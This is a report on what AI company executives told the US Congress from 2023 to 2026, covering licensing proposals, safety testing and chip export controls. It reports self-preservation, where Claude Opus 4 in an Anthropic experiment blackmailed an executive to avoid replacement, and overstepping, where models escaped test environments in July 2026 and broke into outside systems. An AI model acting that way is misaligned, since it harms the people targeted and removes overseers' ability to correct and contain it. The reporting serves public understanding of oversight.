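# What AI company executives have told the US Congress since 2023

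## How congressional testimony works and which AI executives have given it

Committees of the US Congress hold hearings to gather facts for new laws and to question people whose work those laws would affect. Artificial intelligence became a regular subject in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, committees have heard from executives at Microsoft, IBM, and three companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have also heard from executives at the chip designers Nvidia and AMD; CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models; and Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military.

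Most of these witnesses wanted something from Congress, and some of them later wanted something different. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing, as researchers at the think tank CNAS (2023) noted the next day. Under licensing, a company needs government permission to develop or release certain AI systems, and the government can withdraw that permission. Two years later, Altman and three other executives urged senators not to interfere with the industry, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw as a notable shift in stance.

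### From invitation to printed record

An appearance before Congress normally begins with a letter. In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Anthropic about a cyber-espionage campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had misused the company's model, Claude. The letter gave the subject, date and room of the hearing and asked for an answer by 3 December, two weeks before the hearing. The committee wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), but Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, came instead. An invitation allows such a substitution, while a subpoena, a legal order to appear, does not. Committees rarely need subpoenas, and as far as the public record shows, AI executives have so far come by invitation.

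The witness next files written testimony, which is usually longer than the statement the witness reads aloud. Most Senate committees want it 24 to 72 hours ahead, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. House committees often ask for it 24 to 48 hours ahead, and staff use the time to draft questions, according to the Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). House witnesses from outside government must also disclose federal grants and contracts, so that members can judge what interest the witness may have in the matter. The form that Graham (2025) filed covers the previous 36 months.

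At the hearing, members make opening statements and each witness then summarises the written testimony, commonly in five minutes. House rules then guarantee every committee member five minutes to question each witness. Senate rules set no limit, though several committees have adopted the same five minutes. When Altman and three other executives appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, 22 senators attended, and each had little time to press any one executive on a technical point.

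Members can make up some of the loss by sending written questions for the record after the hearing, and the answers appear in the official record. The contents list of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) shows that nine senators sent Altman questions after that hearing. Only one member sent Graham a question. A company's lawyers and policy staff can work on the written answers, so these are probably a better guide to its settled position than spoken testimony. However, they can be slow to appear. A Senate committee must post a transcript or recording of an open meeting within 21 business days, but the printed volume for a September 2023 hearing, which includes the written answers, is dated 2025.

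### Oaths and false statements

Any senator may administer an oath to a witness, and so may the chair of a House committee. The Congressional Research Service found that most committees rarely swear in witnesses at hearings about legislation, and that oaths are more common at investigations and confirmations. Some panels, including the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, swear in every witness. The subcommittee's chair in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, called this "our custom" before swearing in executives of Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Graham took the oath at the House Homeland Security Committee under a committee rule, according to the committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

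Altman took an oath when he first testified, in 2023, because he was appearing before Blumenthal's subcommittee. The Commerce Committee's record of his May 2025 testimony contains no oath before his opening statement.

Sworn and unsworn testimony differ less in law than they seem to. A sworn witness who knowingly lies about something material commits perjury. Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code also makes it a crime, with or without an oath, to lie knowingly about a material fact in an investigation or review that a congressional committee conducts. The usual maximum for either offence is five years in prison. Neither law covers a forecast that turns out wrong or a change of mind, so an executive who asks for licensing one year and opposes it later has broken no law. Checking whether testimony is consistent is therefore up to readers of the record.

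### The main appearances

Blumenthal's subcommittee held a series of three hearings in 2023. Altman testified at the first, along with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a New York University professor (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Amodei testified in July, and Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of Nvidia testified in September. Between the first two of these hearings, the House Science Committee (2023) held one on AI and the national interest, where the witnesses included Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

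Alexandr Wang of Scale AI testified about military AI at a House Armed Services hearing in July 2023. The other two witnesses were Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute and Haniyeh Mahmoudian of the software company DataRobot, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). Accounts of that hearing often include Shyam Sankar of Palantir, but he testified at a Senate Armed Services hearing in April 2023. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the state of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023) lists him as a witness.

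| Date | Committee | Executive and company | Main request or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2023 | Senate Armed Services, cybersecurity subcommittee | Shyam Sankar, Palantir | Urgent Pentagon reforms so that it can use AI |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Sam Altman, OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM | Altman: licences for powerful models. Montgomery: rules for risky uses |
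| 22 June 2023 | House Science, Space, and Technology | Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Support for open research |
| 18 July 2023 | House Armed Services, cyber and innovation subcommittee | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | More military spending on AI, and better use of military data |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Safety tests and a secure chip supply |
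| 12 September 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Brad Smith, Microsoft; William Dally, Nvidia | Smith: licences and a new agency. Dally: rules that vary with risk |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | Sam Altman, OpenAI; Lisa Su, AMD; Michael Intrator, CoreWeave; Brad Smith, Microsoft | Faster building of AI infrastructure, with light regulation |
| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Jack Clark, Anthropic | Export controls and federal testing |
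| 17 December 2025 | House Homeland Security, two subcommittees jointly | Logan Graham, Anthropic; Royal Hansen, Google | Subject: AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity |

Other company witnesses have had less attention. Sankar appeared again before the House Armed Services Committee in September 2024 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) and before the full Senate Armed Services Committee during the Congress that began in January 2025. Dan Tadross of Scale AI and David Ferris of the Canadian AI company Cohere testified at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). Sandra Joyce, who runs threat intelligence at Google, has testified on frontier models and cybersecurity to a House Homeland Security subcommittee, and Tech Policy Press transcribed the session.

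The lawmakers who called the hearings differed in their views, as did the executives who testified. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had just circulated a legislative framework whose first item was a licensing regime for companies developing high-risk AI. Smith praised the framework and asked for licences. In May 2025 the Commerce chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by attacking European regulation and President Biden's AI policy, and promised a bill to remove barriers to AI. Altman replied that Cruz's remarks had inspired him. If an executive's requests changed between those dates, the change may reflect new convictions or business interests, but it also reflects which lawmakers had invited the executive to testify.

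### The AI Insight Forums

On 13 September 2023, the day after Smith and Dally testified, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought technology executives to a closed meeting with senators. It was the first of his AI Insight Forums, which were not hearings. The Washington Times (2023) described the plan as a private discussion that would bypass the traditional committee structure.

Altman attended, as did Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Bill Gates, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer told reporters afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, but the question was too broad for their agreement to settle much. Musk said publicly that a referee was needed. Zuckerberg and Tristan Harris,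 a critic of the technology industry, reportedly clashed during the meeting over the safety of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Eight more forums took place by early December 2023, on subjects including jobs, elections, copyright, catastrophic risk and national security. Hawley and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the forums were closed to the public. Hawley saw no reason to take advice from the largest technology companies in private, and Warren complained that senators could not question the guests aloud. Schumer answered that people speak more frankly away from cameras and that the committees would continue to hold public hearings.

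Both sides had a point, though the objection has held up better. Senate rules require committees to keep a transcript or recording of even closed meetings, unless their members vote otherwise. That rule didn't apply to a forum held outside the committees, so what the public knows about the first one comes mostly from participants who chose to talk. Schumer's office did publish written statements from participants in the series, but one by Wang on Schumer's website was probably for a later forum.

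In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, turned the discussions into a roadmap. It left the drafting of laws to the committees and set a goal of at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) gives the $32 billion as a total for three years and reports that Congress has done little to follow up on the roadmap.

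### The breaches of 2026 and the call for sworn testimony

Private contact between the companies and Congress grew in 2026. In April OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security staff about new models with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI called its briefing one of several for House and Senate committees that week. The Homeland Security Committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, was also holding private roundtables with executives. In June Altman urged lawmakers to fund government testing of models and to reject a requirement for approval before release, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026). Public hearings on AI continued, sometimes without witnesses from the companies that build it. The witnesses at the Senate Banking Committee's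 June hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), came from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute critical of the industry.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had got out of their test environments and broken into outside organisations' systems. Altman and Huang were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, within days, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026).

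On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*. The letter to Altman, published by the Office of Representative Greg Casar (2026), contained 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August. The members asked when OpenAI had learned of the breach, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, how it monitored models under test, and what it still did not know. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) also wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to request immediate public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath.

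House Democrats could only request a hearing because they were in the minority, and the majority's chairs decide which hearings take place. Their letters were also a weak way to get truthful answers. Section 1001 covers inquiries that a committee authorises, so it probably wouldn't cover a misleading reply to a group of individual members.

Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, had more power to insist on a response when he opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September. He too began with a letter. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to ABC News. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers named in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) were outside experts, including the AI researcher Geoffrey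 Hinton.

The chief executives did meet Speaker Johnson, over lunch at the White House on 29 September. President Trump's guests included Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg, and Johnson left without committing to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He spoke instead about a statement of principles from the industry.

As of early December 2026, there are no known reports that the sworn hearing Casar and Ramirez requested has taken place. The private meetings had some value as substitutes. In a classified room, a company can describe an unpatched software flaw, which would be reckless on live video, and staff can ask questions for longer than five minutes. But such briefings leave no published transcript or answers that outside researchers can compare with the company's own account or with what an executive says a year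 later. Senators were still demanding action on 25 November, when *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected their reactions to news that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to leave the matter until next year.

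## Licences and rules for AI: Altman, Montgomery, Smith and Dally

The executives who testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023 disagreed about what a law on AI should regulate. Altman and Smith wanted the government to license the most capable models. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. Dally accepted licences for dangerous uses and thought existing law could deal with most other companies.

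### Altman's proposal

Altman made two versions of his proposal, and the written one is more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with incentives for companies that complied fully. Companies would test their models before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. A broad group of experts would write the safety standards and update them regularly. Governments would coordinate internationally, perhaps through a joint oversight body.

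The word "or" leaves a lot open. Unlike a licence, registration only obliges a company to tell the government about a model.

Altman was bolder when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. His answer, in Hendrix's transcript, does not mention registration. He said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and give it the power to revoke licences. He would write tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and require models to pass them before deployment. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham had compared AI companies to builders of nuclear plants and suggested that the threat of losing a licence, and so the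 business, would make them careful. Altman agreed that an agency should have that power.

Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for international regulation of AI. He said the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because of its power over the chip supply chain and the leading AI companies.

### How the scheme would treat one model

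Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a law could define which AI models need a licence. Altman said the easier method was to set a threshold for the computing used in training and adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to require a licence for models with certain capabilities. Pressed for examples, he named the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

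The choice between a computing threshold and a capability threshold matters most before training starts. A company can estimate in advance how much computing it will use, so under a computing threshold it would know when to apply for a licence. Under a capability threshold, it would often find out that it needed one only after developing the model, because it cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until the model exists. Altman wanted licences to cover development as well as release, but he did not explain how a regulator should deal with this problem.

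Under Altman's proposal, after getting a licence and training a model, the company would test it for dangerous capabilities, and independent auditors would check the results. A model that passed would go on sale. If the company later broke the safety standards, the agency would take away its licence. Altman did not specify a pass mark for the tests or say who would choose or pay the auditors. He also did not say whether the agency would approve each model itself or license the company and let it decide what to release. A model that failed the tests could still be stolen.

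Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model must pass. In *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman described OpenAI's own practice instead. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, and small changes to existing models went through fewer tests. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as the percentage of outputs in a risk category that the model should refuse. At other times it relied on a judgement that its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. A company can run itself this way, but an agency with the power to close a business would need criteria that a court could review. Altman acknowledged that how to define the covered models and how to spare smaller firms unnecessary regulation were still open questions.

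Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The products OpenAI was selling in May 2023 would therefore not have needed a licence.

### Montgomery's precision regulation

IBM sells AI to other businesses, and its executive wanted the law to regulate how those businesses use it. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, compared AI to a wrench. A worker can use the same wrench on a desk or an aeroplane, but different rules apply to each product. She called it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications.

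IBM called its alternative "precision regulation", and it had four parts. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses. The government would define those uses clearly, so that companies knew in advance which rules applied. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and developers would disclose technical information about a model's performance and training data. Finally, companies with high-risk systems would assess the effects on the public, test for bias, and attest that they had done so.

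Montgomery gave different senators different answers about a new agency. When Graham asked whether the country should have an agency to regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." Asked whether AI tools should need licences, she said some potentially should. She told Senator Chris Coons that existing agencies could already act in their own fields, but agreed with him that they lacked resources. She answered "Oh, absolutely" when Senator Cory Booker asked if she could imagine the need for a nimble, specialised agency.

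She made her position clear a week later in an opinion article in The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. She argued that a new regulator would take years to build and would know nothing about railways or cars. She wanted Congress to give every existing agency the skills to handle AI in its own field instead. A central body of experts would advise the agencies but have no power to regulate.

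In June, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023) also asked for preemption, meaning that a federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Montgomery wanted agencies to enforce the rules and opposed a private right of action, which would let injured people sue under the new law. At the hearing, however, Blumenthal had suggested that the duty of care she favoured suited a private right of action, and she had replied, "that's exactly right". The written answer is probably the better statement of IBM's position.

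Montgomery's plan and Altman's would treat the same model differently. Suppose one company builds a large model into a chatbot that recommends restaurants, and a bank uses the same model to assess loan applications. Under Altman's plan, the developer needs a licence before either customer gets the model, and the new agency asks nothing more of the bank. Under Montgomery's plan, the developer needs no licence but must disclose how it trained the model and how well the model performs. The chatbot company must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and the bank must test for bias, assess the effects on applicants and keep monitoring the system. If the bank switched to a small model below the licensing threshold, Altman's agency would have no role, but the bank's duties under Montgomery's plan would stay the same.

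Each plan has a gap that the other partly fills. Altman's proposed agency would not cover a small, biased lending model, although existing discrimination law would still apply to the bank. Montgomery's rules depend on a business using AI for a known purpose, so they would do little about someone who asks a general chatbot for help making a pathogen. Hirono similarly objected that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, and she doubted that rules about uses could distinguish between the two.

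### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework and Smith's support for it

Blumenthal and Hawley combined the two approaches in the framework they circulated in September 2023. Under the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test before deployment, control its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules.

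The other four headings in the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023, archived by AGORA) cover lawsuits by people whom AI systems harm, export limits, public disclosure, and protections for consumers and children. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

The senators gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as an example of a model that would need a licence. This was a lower threshold than the executives had suggested. Altman had excluded the models of the day. Smith used "frontier" for models more capable than GPT-4 when he described voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House, and Dally also excluded the then-current version of ChatGPT from the term. Smith endorsed the framework without addressing this difference.

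In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) divided AI into applications, the models behind them and the data centres that run the models, and proposed different duties for each. He thought existing law, properly enforced, would be enough for most applications. Developers of frontier models would need licences, and might have to notify the regulator of large training runs and submit to extensive tests before release. At the hearing, he compared this to a driving licence and said a company could not make a model available "until you pass through that gate" (Tech Policy Press transcript). This is close to prior approval, which requires the government to clear a particular model before release. No other executive endorsed the idea so plainly in 2023.

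Smith also asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the power grid. His model was the lift brake invented by Elisha Otis, which city building codes later made compulsory. The plan had four components:

1. Regulators would define which systems need brakes. They could begin with highly capable systems that act on large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, run at least partly by themselves, and could do large-scale harm if they failed.
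2. Developers would build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage the system or switch it off.
3. The companies operating these systems would test and monitor them regularly, and prove that their staff could use the brakes.
4. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, where the operator could intervene if the brake in the software failed.

Three more duties were modelled on the "know your customer" rules that make banks check whom they are dealing with. Data-centre operators, and in some cases developers, would have to know who was using powerful models for sensitive purposes. Developers would have to know their cloud by running highly capable models only in data centres licensed for security and safety. Companies that deploy AI would have to help the public recognise AI-made content by marking images and video, at least where these could do significant harm.

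Microsoft runs some of the world's largest data centres. The licensing Smith supported would have cost the company money, but it would probably have cost smaller competitors more relative to their size. It could therefore also have helped Microsoft compete, though that does not make the security argument wrong.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who testified alongside Smith, thought audits, assessments and certifications were only half measures. In his view, companies turn such procedures into box-checking and keep the business models that cause the harm. He wanted Congress to ban some practices, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. He praised the framework for combining many tools, but his criticism applies to its licence conditions, which are mostly procedures. A company could meet them all and still release a harmful product, unless the oversight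 body also decided what counted as safe enough.

### Dally's narrower licences

In *Testimony of Bill Dally*, Dally (2023) noted that medicine, flying, driving and banking already require licences. He wrote that AI services in such high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well", and that less risky uses might need lighter rules. When he spoke, he changed "should be" to "could be" and added "when necessary". He thought the government should regulate the thousands of start-ups working on new models and AI techniques "as any other business". His licences, like Montgomery's rules, would depend on how AI is used.

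Dally dismissed the fear behind Altman's proposal, telling the senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality" because an AI can affect only what people connect to its outputs. He said that in any critical application, a person should stand between the output and the possible harm. But he also warned that frontier models might have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect, which weakens his claim that an AI can do only what people train it to do. His assurance that an AI "resides exactly where we put it" is also hard to reconcile with the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

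### Would licensing have protected the largest companies?

Critics of licensing worried that it would protect the companies asking for it. Marcus warned at the May hearing that a regulator could impose burdens that only big companies could bear. Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and preferred to let injured people sue. Altman answered that the regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He said smaller companies, independent researchers and open models would mostly fall below the licensing threshold, though some rules might still apply to them.

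This is a good answer for most start-ups, because a firm that builds on someone else's model or trains a small one would not need a licence. Companies that can pay for a frontier training run can probably also afford the paperwork for a licence.

The answer is weaker for companies just behind the leaders, which are the most likely to take business from OpenAI. They would need permission from a new agency, under standards the leading companies had probably helped write. When Kennedy asked who might be qualified to run the agency, Altman offered to send recommendations.

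Open models would also lose their exemption as they improved. If regulators lowered the computing threshold because algorithms had become more efficient, smaller projects would cross it. A capability threshold would cover an open model of any size as soon as it could help design a pathogen. Its developer could not comply as OpenAI could, because revoking a licence does not retrieve the copies that people have downloaded. For the most capable models, licensing would therefore have favoured companies that keep their models closed. The danger might justify that advantage, but Altman's threshold does not prevent it. Smith conceded that the effect on open models needed more thought.

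Others thought licensing was premature. Kennedy said in September 2023 that senators were "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill, and Altman's answers supported him, since OpenAI could not yet define the covered models or supply a fixed list of tests. But an agency takes years to build, as Montgomery pointed out in arguing against one, so if Congress waited until dangerous models arrived, the agency would not be ready in time. Registration, the alternative in Altman's written testimony, would have been a better first step. The government could have seen what companies were building while the tests improved, with little burden on new competitors.

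### What became of the framework

Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted the framework or any other licensing system for AI models.

He and Hawley returned with a narrower bill in September 2025. Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to put it through a federal evaluation programme before releasing it, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A company that deployed such a model without taking part would pay $1 million for each day of operation. This was the kind of threshold that Altman had called easiest. The senators no longer asked for a licensing regime covering facial recognition and other high-risk uses.

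By the spring of 2026, lawmakers were also working on a bipartisan bill that would make developers of the largest models publish information about how they train them, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported. The White House had also released its own framework, which would override state AI laws. Companies wanted a single federal rule instead of separate ones in states such as California, New York and Colorado. Montgomery had asked for both disclosure and preemption of state laws three years earlier.

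### Altman's later positions

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, in the hearing that Lima-Strong transcribed. When Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Asked whether NIST, the federal body that develops measurements and voluntary standards, needed to set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He said he found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" from the states, and asked for one light-touch federal framework.

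His answer on prior approval contradicts what he told Kennedy in 2023. A test that a model "has to pass before it can be deployed" is a form of prior approval, whoever runs it. In his defence, Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed version, and Altman had always intended his licences for future models. Neither defence was convincing by June 2026, when models were far more capable and Altman again urged lawmakers to reject a requirement for approval before release, as Stanciuc reported.

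In 2023 Altman wanted the government to bring experts together to write and update safety standards, and a licensing agency could not have worked without them. By 2025 he regarded standards from NIST as optional. This was a retreat but not quite a reversal, because he could still have wanted another body to write them.

Altman's view of state laws does not contradict his earlier testimony. In 2023 he asked for national and international rules and did not defend a role for the states. But the kind of federal law that would replace state rules did change. Replacing state laws with a strict national licence would leave companies under close supervision, while replacing them with a light federal framework could leave companies with fewer duties than before.

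In June 2026, Altman asked Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead of requiring approvals. This fits his 2023 request for outside testing but removes the consequence of failing. A government laboratory that cannot block releases can warn a company about a dangerous model, but the company decides what to do.

In September 2026, two months after disclosing its models' breaches, OpenAI supported mandatory national safety requirements. This is consistent with Altman's 2023 written testimony, in which he called it "vital" that companies meet safety requirements and proposed government action to ensure they did. It doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI supports licensing again, because a law can require companies to test their models and report the results, and fine those that don't, without giving any agency the power to refuse permission.

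## Safety tests and export controls: Amodei, Clark and the chip companies

Dario Amodei testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman had asked it to support licensing for AI. Amodei wanted every powerful new model to pass safety tests before release. He also wanted tighter control of the chips and machines that AI depends on, because he thought the United States could safely impose strict tests only if it kept its lead over rivals. Anthropic has since continued to call for chip controls but has asked for less on testing.

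### Amodei's forecast

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) illustrated the pace of AI progress by multiplying the number of chips used to train a model, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year. Chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year.

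At the slow end of these ranges, one year's growth is 2 × 1.4 × 2, or about 5.7 times, where the 1.4 is the yearly growth of something that doubles every two years. At the fast end, it is 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times. Over three years, growth would total between about 180 and 8,000 times.

The product measures what goes into training, though Amodei called it a rough measure of a system's "power or intelligence". Twenty times the input does not make a model twenty times as capable, and one cannot tell from the product which abilities will appear.

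Amodei grouped the risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation were already problems. In two to three years, AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it to cause large-scale destruction. Later still, people might lose control of highly autonomous systems, which at the extreme could threaten humanity. He thought this last risk was too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly, and suggested they practise on nearer ones. He spent most of his testimony on the two-to-three-year risks, particularly those involving biology.

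Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to learn whether AI could supply specialised knowledge that a would-be attacker cannot find in textbooks or on Google. The models of the time could supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this result and saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years unless developers added safeguards, which could allow many more people to attempt a large-scale attack.

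He gave the senators only a general summary and offered them private briefings. That was sensible, since the details could help an attacker, but it meant outsiders could not check the finding.

### How the forecast turned out

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period between July 2025 and July 2026, and the companies began taking precautions slightly before then. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model, because it could no longer rule out through testing that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or similar weapon. In July OpenAI took a comparable step with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. Neither company concluded that its model had definitely crossed the danger threshold, and OpenAI reported no definitive evidence that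 the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave Congress some of the company's test scores in June 2025. On a set of evaluations about pandemic pathogens, a Claude model from February 2025 scored about 50 out of 100 and one from May scored over 80, according to *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025). On the hardest questions in another biological evaluation, Claude models did better than human experts.

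Amodei was therefore about right on the direction and the date. These results do not prove his strongest claim, that models would supply every missing piece, because such tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. No large-scale attack of this kind is publicly known, but that does not refute his forecast, because it assumed that developers would not add safeguards, and they did.

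### Tests that a model would have to pass

Amodei compared the models of the near future to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. He wanted models tested before release and at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers could deal with a dangerous ability before going further. The tests would involve outside testers and government security experts. They would focus first on threats to national security, but could also cover bias, privacy, misinformation and a system's capacity to escape control. Seven companies had just promised the White House to do some of this testing. Amodei wanted Congress to make testing compulsory and to require models to meet set standards before deployment.

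Amodei described the best case as "prior restraint", in which tests detect a danger before it reaches the public, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing. He expected the tests to miss some dangers, perhaps repeatedly, so he agreed that regulators also needed a way to recall or modify a model that had passed. He suggested in writing that NIST oversee the process, but told the senators he did not mind whether they used a new agency or an existing one, as long as they acted fast.

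Amodei acknowledged that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that it was hard to find everything a model might do without first releasing it widely. He asked Congress to fund research on measurement through NIST and the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public pool of computing for researchers. He told Blumenthal that without good measurement, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Bad tests could also hold back a safe model. When Blumenthal asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers, Amodei agreed that they needed a very high level of expertise, but he cared more that regulators should be able to replace a test once they learned that it did not work.

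In his written testimony, but not in his opening statement, he warned that strict standards might lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development", because AI was hard to control even for developers who made safety a priority. He wrote that this slowdown "may be a necessary outcome", but he hoped that companies would instead race to build the first system that could meet the standards.

He linked the tests to the supply chain because a slowdown in the United States alone could let China catch up. He wanted the government to secure chipmaking machines, chips, and the trained models on companies' servers, which thieves could copy. This would give the country "breathing room" to impose strict standards without losing its lead. Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown again in June 2026, days after filing to go public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future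 Alarming Voters* (2026). This time, it said its peers around the world would have to agree and someone would have to enforce the agreement.

### Clark's testimony

On 25 June 2025, Clark told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that AI far beyond existing systems might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He said the United States had to build it first and make it safe. He asked for stronger controls on advanced chips going to China and for export restrictions on the weights of certain models (their trained parameters). He also wanted federal agencies, especially the intelligence services, to adopt AI faster.

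Much of the hearing was about enforcement. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, described the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to build location checks into controlled chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Clark said the Commerce Department needed more technical staff to design the controls and monitor compliance (Export Compliance Daily, *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls*, 2025).

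His main evidence about China came from Anthropic's tests of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On some evaluations relevant to national security, the original R1 and a May 2025 update were each about six months behind the best American models when released. The updated R1 also refused fewer dangerous requests than Claude did. Of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning, it refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused about half (13 and 12).

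It is hard to tell from a six-month gap how well export controls work. A shortage of chips may have kept DeepSeek behind, or DeepSeek may have come that close despite the shortage. Either way, six months is little time for the kind of testing Amodei had described.

Clark also told the committee about an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. They let it read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude tried to blackmail the executive by threatening to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, though Anthropic had not yet seen this in the real world. He argued that America could manage such risks at home but not in China. But the experiment supports testing more than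 export controls, because the fault was in an American model.

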